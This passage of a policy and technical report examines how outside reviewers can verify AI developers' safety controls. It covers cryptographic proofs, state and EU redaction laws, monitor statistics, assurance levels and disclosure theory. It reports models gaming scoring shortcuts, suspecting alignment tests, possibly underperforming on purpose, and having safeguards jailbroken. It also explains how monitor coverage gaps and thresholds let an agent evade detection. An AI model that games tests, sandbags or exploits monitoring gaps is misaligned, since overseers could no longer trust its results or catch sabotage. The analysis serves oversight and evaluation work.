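| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters, text generation | About 0.7 seconds per token at best | Xia and colleagues |

*DiFR* calls these proofs impractical for commercial services, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to make the commitments. The estimate now looks too pessimistic because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a developer can commit to a model's weights once and reuse the commitment, and newer systems prove a whole answer at once instead of starting again for each token.

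An evaluation also involves far less text than a commercial service. A test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers would take about four days at the best speed reported for the small Gemma model. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim to have proved 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, the same test would take under three hours. The claim comes from a company blog and hasn't been peer reviewed, so reviewers shouldn't plan around it yet.

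Checks that need less computation give up some secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the model's whole calculation, then reveals selected parts for checking. The proof includes some of the model's weights, which a developer may not want to share.

### What the cryptography can't check

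A reviewer can use any of these methods correctly and still examine the wrong system. Xia and colleagues note that a developer could keep a large model's architecture but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. They also found that the version of zkLLM they tested accepted a proof after the weights had been changed, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. Even a sound proof about one model doesn't show that customers are using that model. A test in a separate enclave can't show this either, though customers could compare the fingerprints if the developer also ran its public service in enclaves.

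The test may also be a poor one. An enclave can calculate the score correctly even if the questions are too easy. Keeping the questions secret makes a poor test harder to spot, because other experts can't judge whether it covers the most dangerous requests. The evaluator could show the questions to a few independent specialists, but each of them would be another possible source of leaks.

These methods also can't show that the developer handed over everything relevant. A commitment covers only the files someone chose to include, and it can't show that they were accurate to begin with. In the Hugging Face case, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A fingerprint taken after the spoofing would have matched the spoofed version. Taking fingerprints automatically as agents work, on a system they can't alter, would reveal later changes but not unrecorded actions.

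Brundage and colleagues don't think the two highest assurance levels are technically or organisationally feasible yet. At the top level, an auditor should be able to rule out significant deception by the company. Better enclaves and proofs would help, but reviewers would still need to talk to staff and inspect the company's systems. For example, a developer could prove that its monitor caught 80 of 100 planted sessions without revealing how the monitor works. But it could leave out that some of its agents run on servers the monitor doesn't cover, which a reviewer might find out by asking an engineer.

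## What the law lets developers redact

Developers have voluntarily shared most of what reviewers have seen so far. California now requires the largest developers to publish safety documents, New York and Illinois will soon do the same, and the European Union makes them answer to a regulator. All of these rules let developers withhold some details. They differ most in who, if anyone, can read the details that the public can't.

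Under the three American states' laws, the public gets a document with its redactions marked, and officials get little more. In Europe, officials should get the full text, but the public may get only a summary.

### Three states, one redaction clause

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

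The developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. As far as the reasons for the redaction allow, it must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. It must keep the redacted information for five years.

METR thought that one passage Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property in a 2026 risk report was only commercially sensitive. That might not justify a redaction in a document that SB 53 requires. The law allows redactions that are necessary to protect specific things, such as trade secrets. Commercial sensitivity isn't on the list, so the passage would have to qualify as a trade secret.

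New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment that gave it its current form, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law, in almost the same words. It requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

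New York weakened its rule on keeping unredacted safety protocols before the law took effect. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version signed in December 2025 required developers to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The amendment signed in March 2026 requires only five years and doesn't specify when they start. If they start at publication, a developer could delete the full text while customers are still using the model.

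Illinois also copied the redaction clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a regulatory template and identifies the mandatory independent audit as one of Illinois's most notable additions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028 and commission an audit of their compliance every year.

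The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

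The redaction clause is in the same section of the Act as the duties that the auditor checks, so an auditor could apparently report that a redaction wasn't necessary. That would make something like METR's voluntary tests for redactions part of a legal audit.

The Illinois Act gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general no automatic right to the unredacted audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both offices. Either office can ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions".

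### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish much less than the state laws do, and it doesn't require them to publish a safety framework. Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's duties for general-purpose models as layers: technical information for the authorities, some information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content.

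The Code of Practice adds detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

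Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, their full safety framework and a report on each model. They can redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They also publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. "Sensitive commercial information" covers more than "trade secrets", so the passage that METR thought Anthropic had mislabelled would be easier to withhold in Europe.

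The Code also has longer retention periods. Signatories keep model documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement of the AI Act from August 2026 |
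| What the public gets | A framework and a report on each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same as California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What only officials or auditors get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same for officials, while auditors see unredacted documents | The full framework and model reports, and other documentation on request |
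| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, with the same limit | The Code doesn't ask for an explanation in the public summary |
| How long it must keep the full version | Five years | Five years | Five years, but longer for audit reports | At least ten years for model documentation |

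### Redacting a threshold and a known gap

The invented monitor from earlier reads the coding sessions of employees and internal AI agents. Suppose the developer's full framework says that the monitor flags any session scoring above 0.72 and doesn't yet cover agents on the research servers. Engineers expect to fix that gap in three months. The developer wants to publish the framework without disclosing the threshold or the gap.

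All three state laws would probably allow both redactions on cybersecurity grounds, because either fact would help someone evade the monitor. The published version might read: "The monitor flags sessions that score above [figure removed for cybersecurity reasons]. [One sentence on the monitor's coverage removed for cybersecurity reasons.]"

An attacker can tell even from that second label that the coverage has some limit. The laws require the developer to describe a redaction only as far as its reasons for redacting allow, so it could argue for a vaguer label, such as "one sentence removed", though readers would then learn almost nothing about what was missing.

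Once the engineers have fixed the gap, the developer has little need to keep hiding it, but none of the state laws clearly requires the developer to restore the redacted sentence. The yearly review of the framework would be a good time to do so.

The people who could read the full text depend on where the developer operates:

- In California, the Office of Emergency Services gets a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. The summary might mention the research servers, but the law doesn't give the office the unredacted framework. The attorney general could still seek it in an investigation or a lawsuit.
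- In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets a similar summary. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, including one that makes developers send it their frameworks.
- In Illinois, the auditor reads both sentences. If the framework promised to monitor every internal agent, the auditor might have to report the gap as a material deviation, but the developer could then redact that finding from the copies it publishes and sends to the state.
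- In the EU, the AI Office gets both sentences if the developer has signed the Code. If the developer had left the threshold out of its documents, the office could ask for it.

A simpler option in the American states is to leave both facts out of the framework. A framework has to describe the developer's approach, and a developer can describe its approach to monitoring without giving a threshold or a list of servers. Readers would then see no redaction, and the developer would have none to explain.

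The main limit on this is that all three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer wrote that it monitors all of its internal agents, it would probably break the law, unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The statement "We monitor internal agents for signs of sabotage" would be much harder to challenge.

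An earlier version of California's SB 53 included risk assessments of internal use in its public disclosures. Lawmakers removed them, leaving only confidential summaries for the state (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The monitor in the example watches internal use, so the public can't read the assessment most relevant to it, even in redacted form.

### How officials must protect what they receive

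Public-records requests could expose confidential filings to journalists and competitors, so all three state laws exempt incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use. Illinois also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. The Illinois Act doesn't require developers to give officials the full report, but legislators evidently thought that officials might sometimes obtain it.

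The states also limit who can read the reports on internal use. California and Illinois restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. New York's slightly looser rule requires "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to authorised staff.

California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may consider those risks when it shares reports but doesn't have to. However, New York's law keeps reports exempt from the state's public-records law when the office passes them to another government body.

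Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that confidentiality should also protect public and national security, legal proceedings and the effective implementation of the Act.

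The EU's general law on access to documents also lets the Commission withhold documents if releasing them would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This protection is less absolute than the states' exemptions, because someone can argue that the public interest should prevail.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies too much. Regulators must meet a "strictly necessary" standard that the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and this alone is often enough to obstruct access. Margoni and King view the provision more favourably. They point out that it incorporates the limits in the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest. They think the Act generally gives sensitive details to small audiences and makes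 information needed for accountability public.

The first argument is right that a company can cause delay by spending months disputing what is strictly necessary. But the AI Office seems to have more access to safety documents than the argument implies. The Act requires the authorities to treat the information they collect from these developers, "including trade secrets", as confidential under Article 78. That requirement makes sense only if developers have to hand over their trade secrets.

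### The Commission's August requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and before the end of the month it had sent formal requests for information to AI companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations, monitoring after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other covered copyright and training data.

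Published accounts disagree about when the requests were sent and how many companies received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. Mondaq also says that more than 30 companies got the copyright questions alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total. Boursorama's total fits better with the figures that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, gave in October. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, these were about 10 companies for security and about 20 for copyright.

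Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She also said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work, because the models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to assess. The guidance may matter more in the long run than the questions, since it could influence what evaluators ask to see even when no regulator is involved.

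Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand any additional information it needs to check a developer's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

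A 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer could treat the American fines as a minor expense, although it would probably want to avoid the publicity.

The public knows the subjects of the Commission's questions but not the answers. Article 78 is meant to keep those answers confidential, and the ones about security could well include details like the gap in the invented monitor. But without the answers, outsiders can't yet judge whether companies answered fully or whether any tried to withhold something as a trade secret. Boursorama describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

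### Registered auditors and a voluntary promise

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but a separate California bill, AB 1405 by the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, provides for a state register of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 draft required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out certain audits, and allowed members of the public to report an enrolled auditor for misconduct.

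After the allegations against Delve's auditors, customers might want such a register to help them check who signed a report and whether anyone had complained. But a register doesn't give an auditor the right to read redacted passages, so its value for safety controls depends on another law or a contract granting that access.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence might lead to more of those contracts. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that broke it would face bad publicity but no fine. The auditor would largely have to negotiate its own access and freedom to publish.

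Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must require independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord probably couldn't qualify, because it doesn't legally require anything. If it could, developers might have been able to negotiate the terms of their own audits instead of following Illinois's fixed rules on access and publication.

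### Whether the clauses hide weak practice

The best argument against the redaction clauses is that they justify more secrecy for bad controls than for good ones. A developer can safely publish a fair amount about a well-designed monitor but has a much better security reason to say nothing about a badly designed one. Readers see "removed for cybersecurity reasons" in both cases, so they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

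Officials in California and New York don't routinely get the unredacted framework, so they can't easily tell whether a redaction hides poor practice. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, writes the description of each one and keeps the only full copy. An attorney general who suspected a problem would have to start an investigation without having seen the redacted text.

But narrowing the grounds for redaction could do harm. If California removed the cybersecurity ground, the developer in the example might have to tell everyone, including the employees and agents it monitors, that it isn't watching the research servers. It would more likely rewrite the framework to leave that out. Readers would then see fewer redactions, but they would be worse off because the documents would be vaguer.

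No regulator or court seems to have publicly challenged a redaction under any of these laws, so there is no enforcement record that could settle the argument. New York's law hasn't taken effect, Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is reportedly about loss of control. California's emergency services office must start publishing annual reports in 2027, but these will contain anonymised information about incidents and don't have to cover redactions.

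Giving a second reader the full text would probably help more than narrowing the grounds for withholding it. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. It could go further at little risk by having auditors send their unredacted reports directly to the attorney general, since the Act already exempts those reports from public-records requests. States could also set an end date for redactions that hide known weaknesses. A developer that needs three months to fix a weakness could keep it secret for that long, then either publish the redacted text or explain to an official why the fix is late.

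## How much detail it takes to convince a reviewer

Giving a second reader the full text of a redacted document helps only if the extra details let her tell a good control from a bad one, and many details don't. A developer with a poor monitor can describe it at as much length as a developer with a good one, but would have more trouble passing a test that someone else designed. In general, the harder it would be for a developer with poor controls to produce a piece of evidence, the more that evidence should persuade a reviewer.

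Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 10, a reviewer who thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false should put the odds at 10 to 1 in its favour. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence should barely change her view, however many pages she has read.

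*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) applied this idea to a published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. A dangerous model might have failed those tests too, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

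### Six ways to support one claim

This example again uses the invented monitor for coding sessions, which caught 80 of every 100 harmful sessions that staff planted. The developer has since improved it and now claims that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the harmful sessions it reads. The table lists six kinds of support for that claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of support | What the reviewer gets | How a developer with a poor monitor could provide it |
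|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A signed statement that the claim is true | By lying, or by believing something it never tested |
| Description | An account of what the monitor reads and who follows up its flags | By describing a sensible design that works badly |
| Selected results | A perfect score on 50 planted sessions | By running many tests and showing the best one |
| Full results | Every test since January, including the misses | By planting sessions that are easy to catch |
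| A test chosen by the reviewer | The monitor's verdicts on sessions she wrote herself | By making the monitor stricter for the test |
| Independent reproduction | A separate team's results, using its own sessions on the monitor in daily use | By deceiving both teams, or by luck if both overlook the same weakness |

Even if an assertion gives an evaluator no data to check, it has some value if the developer would suffer for making a false one. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

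Selected results look more convincing than they are. Suppose a good monitor misses 1 in 1,000 harmful sessions and a poor one misses 1 in 20. The good monitor would catch all 50 planted sessions in a test about 95% of the time, and the poor one about 8% of the time, so the good monitor is about 12 times as likely to get a perfect score. But if the developer ran 20 such tests and showed only the best, the poor monitor would have about an 80% chance of at least one perfect score, and the good monitor would be only about 1.25 times as likely to have one. The reviewer sees the same 50 sessions either way, so she needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

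This ranking applies to claims about how well a control performs, but a description can be enough for other purposes. If a developer admits that its monitor reads sessions only after they end, a reviewer can usually believe it, because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness.

### Two calculations that don't need the settings

A reviewer can learn a lot about the monitor without seeing its cut-off or its instructions. Suppose an early version reads a random 10% of sessions and catches 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and that each session is independent of the others. The monitor then has a 9% chance of catching any one harmful session (0.1 × 0.9). If an agent carries out ten harmful sessions, the monitor has about a 39% chance of missing all of them (0.91¹⁰) and about a 61% chance of catching at least one.

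Making the monitor more accurate would barely help. If it caught 99% of the harmful sessions it read, the chance of at least one detection would rise only to about 65%. If it instead read every session and still caught 90% of the harmful ones, its chance of missing all ten would be one in ten billion. This supports METR's advice that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the chances of catching each harmful session are independent. If the developer monitors everything on 10% of its servers instead of a random 10% of sessions, and all ten harmful sessions run on one server, the chance of catching any of them is only about 10%. Monitoring every session has a similar problem if one kind of sabotage gets past the monitor every time. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer chooses which sessions to monitor and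 what kinds of sabotage the monitor tends to miss.

She should also ask who investigates the flags. At the earlier rate of one false alarm per 200 harmless sessions, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would get about 5 false alarms a day at 10% coverage and about 50 at full coverage. If staff can investigate only 20 a day, the extra coverage is worth less than the calculation suggests.

The reviewer can check the claimed miss rate with her own test. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful sessions, its chance of catching all 300 in her test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a worse monitor's chance is even smaller. So if the monitor catches all 300, she can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. She would need 3,000 tests without a miss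 to lower the limit to 0.1%, and a single miss among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

The result applies only to sessions like the ones she tested. If her 300 sessions cover six kinds of sabotage equally, she has 50 of each, and catching all 50 of one kind shows only that the monitor's miss rate for that kind is below about 6%. She should also include harmless sessions, since a monitor that flags everything would otherwise pass.

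Writing representative sessions is probably the hardest part, because the reviewer has to imagine what a capable agent would try, and the agent may try something else. Knowing more about the monitor's architecture could help her target its likely weak points, but she doesn't need the exact settings. Of the six layers of detail described earlier, the two calculations require the monitor's coverage and performance, a little of its architecture, and some proof that the tested version is the one in use.

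### Reviewing a method when nobody else can run the test

Reviewers can't always run the test themselves. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and train further, and wanted to know how dangerous somebody could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

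OpenAI thought few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skills to repeat this work, so it asked outsiders to assess its methods and evidence in what it calls a methodology review. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, methods and testing software, and they had an hour to question the paper's authors.

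OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, since an attacker might do the same. It also created a new test on that subject with questions the model couldn't have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test.

OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

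- The reviewers wanted every test to give the model several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some places and expected little extra gain from repeating everything.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory procedures, from its criteria for dangerous capability, because it covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
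- They wanted a comparison that counted a closed model's refusals as failures, to show what an open model might add. OpenAI said that its closed models already refused few of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

These explanations let outsiders judge the disagreement for themselves, which they could not do from a statement that experts had reviewed the work. However, OpenAI does not explain in the model card why it rejected the eight less urgent recommendations.

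The review improved the evidence, because a test with fewer flaws is harder for a dangerous model to pass by accident. It gave less protection against false or selective reporting, because the reviewers of the method still depended on OpenAI to run most of the experiments. SecureBio also tested a modified version of the model itself, which is stronger evidence. OpenAI's two summaries of SecureBio's results differ, however. Wallace and colleagues write that the modified model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average, while the model card puts it below o3 in reliability and depth. Both may be true, because the model card covers more kinds of test, but they give slightly different impressions.

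### What a result needs beside it

A test score can mislead even when the developer reports it honestly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. It separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well a safeguard resists attack, and comparisons between models, because each needs a different test.

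When evaluators make a claim about a safeguard, OpenAI wants them to report which safeguards were on, how they attacked them, and how much effort they allowed. It also wants the attack to match what the adversary could do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts built custom software that reused a successful trick throughout a conversation, and the attack worked on all the harmful hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. A team that only typed prompts by hand might have reported that the safeguards held, which could have been accurate for amateur attackers but badly wrong for experts.

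The amount of computation used in a test also matters. In another of the institute's hacking tests, raising the models' limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether the model would have done better with more tokens.

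OpenAI also lists ways a valid-looking score can be wrong. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse to answer, have seen the questions before, or fail because the task is impossible. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after staff found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts.

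A model may also perform badly on purpose. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. This is a reason to doubt the reassuring scores, and Apollo could not have reported it without access to the model's written reasoning.

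Most of the details on OpenAI's list would reveal little about a safeguard's design, so a developer could usually let evaluators publish them. But OpenAI recommends these disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns, which leaves room to withhold the awkward ones. It also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense if customers use the models that way, but evaluators should be free to choose other tools.

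### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers. At a higher level, the auditor has more reason to be confident in the conclusion, whether it is good or bad. Brundage and colleagues also give cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
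| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud |
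| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, and compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of computing, surprise inspections, and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

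The biggest change between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is who supplies the evidence. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. For example, she might repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model she examined is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who believed the company would use any opportunity to deceive its auditors.

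They also warn about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company. She may test the best-protected product and miss a riskier internal model. The developer may change a filter after the audit. Several safe components may be dangerous in combination, or a company may protect its public service well and its stored model weights badly.

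The unmonitored research servers in the earlier example are a gap of this kind. An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss them, but an AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of learning about them from an interview or incident record.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for what a developer gives the evaluators of a model, as opposed to how much confidence the final conclusion deserves. They combine access to the model, information about it, and time:

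- **Access Level 1.** Evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning, try versions without safety training and switch filters off. They learn how the filters work in outline and how well they perform. They get at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.
- **Access Level 2.** Evaluators can also train the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and see how the filters respond to each prompt and answer. They get fuller descriptions of the developer's own tests.
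- **Access Level 3.** Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal calculations and test the filters directly. They also get the filter thresholds, the adversarial prompts used in safety training and the full internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them.

Evaluators learn a filter's performance at the lowest of these levels but its exact threshold only at the highest, which fits the calculations for the monitor. The proposal isn't entirely consistent about thresholds, because its separate list of safeguard information puts them in the middle category. Still, a developer shouldn't need to hide the error rates to hide a threshold.

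Time can matter as much as access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are little use to a team without time to read them. An evaluator would probably learn more from three weeks with the error rates and a working filter than from three days with the complete design.

### What silence implies

Reviewers also have to decide what to infer when a developer won't show them something. Economists in the early 1980s asked a similar question about what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing about a product's quality.

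In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may disclose their quality even when they could keep it secret. Suppose the quality of developers' controls is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each developer knows its own quality, and any of them can prove it for free. If nobody discloses anything, customers assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by proving its quality. Customers then know that the silent developers are below 0.5 and assume 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 discloses as well. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosing, so customers can assume that a silent developer has the worst controls.

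In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the damage done when rivals use the information. If disclosure costs every developer the same amount, *c*, a developer of quality *q* that discloses ends up with *q* − *c*. If all developers below some cut-off *t* stay silent, customers value each of them at the average, *t*/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. For example, if disclosure costs 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent and customers value them at 0.2. If it costs 0.5 or more, hardly anyone discloses.

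An NDA reduces the harm from disclosure because fewer people can misuse the information. Suppose it cuts that harm from 0.2 to 0.05. The cut-off for disclosure then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so developers with values between 0.1 and 0.4 now show their controls to partners. A partner should lower its estimate of a developer that still refuses from 0.2 to 0.05. Refusing to show a control to a reviewer who has offered to sign an NDA is therefore a worse sign than leaving it out of a public document.

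In this example, the option of confidential disclosure leaves every developer of quality below 0.25 worse off. A developer of quality 0.15 could previously stay silent and pass for 0.2. Its best choice now is to disclose, which leaves it with 0.10 after the cost of disclosure. The weakest developers therefore have a reason to stop confidential review from becoming normal.

These models make two assumptions that don't always hold for real developers. The first is that reviewers can verify whatever a developer discloses, but reviewers can check a monitor's results much more easily than a description of it. The second is that developers know how well their own controls work. A developer that has never tested its monitor may be silent because it has nothing to report, and one that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a measurement exists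 before they ask to see it.

Some developers also have more to lose from disclosure than others. As with the redaction clauses, a developer with weak controls has a stronger security reason to stay silent. But a leading developer may have the most valuable designs to protect, so a reviewer can infer less about the quality of the controls from silence about architecture than from silence about error rates.

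The unraveling argument also works only if the audience notices silence and draws the right conclusion from it. Companies could leave METR's four-company pilot silently, so nobody outside could have held a departure against them. Even people who notice silence may be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that when a sender disclosed nothing, people tended to assume the hidden information was better than it was.

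Auditors can respond more formally. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite financial auditing standards, which are somewhat milder. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, and reserves an adverse opinion for accounts she has found to be seriously wrong. Declining to give an opinion seems better when the developer has a plausible security reason for refusing access, since it withholds a favourable report without claiming to know what the withheld evidence shows.

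### How reviewers judge what they see

A reviewer with good evidence can still misjudge it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a method for writing and checking safety cases. They warn about confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but note that these reviewers usually arrive late.

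Reviewers can also be biased toward conclusions they already hold. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers papers with identical methods but different results. They judged the papers much more harshly when the results contradicted their own views. An evaluator who already thinks a model is safe might likewise accept a weak argument that it is. METR rates Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions, which should help reduce this bias.

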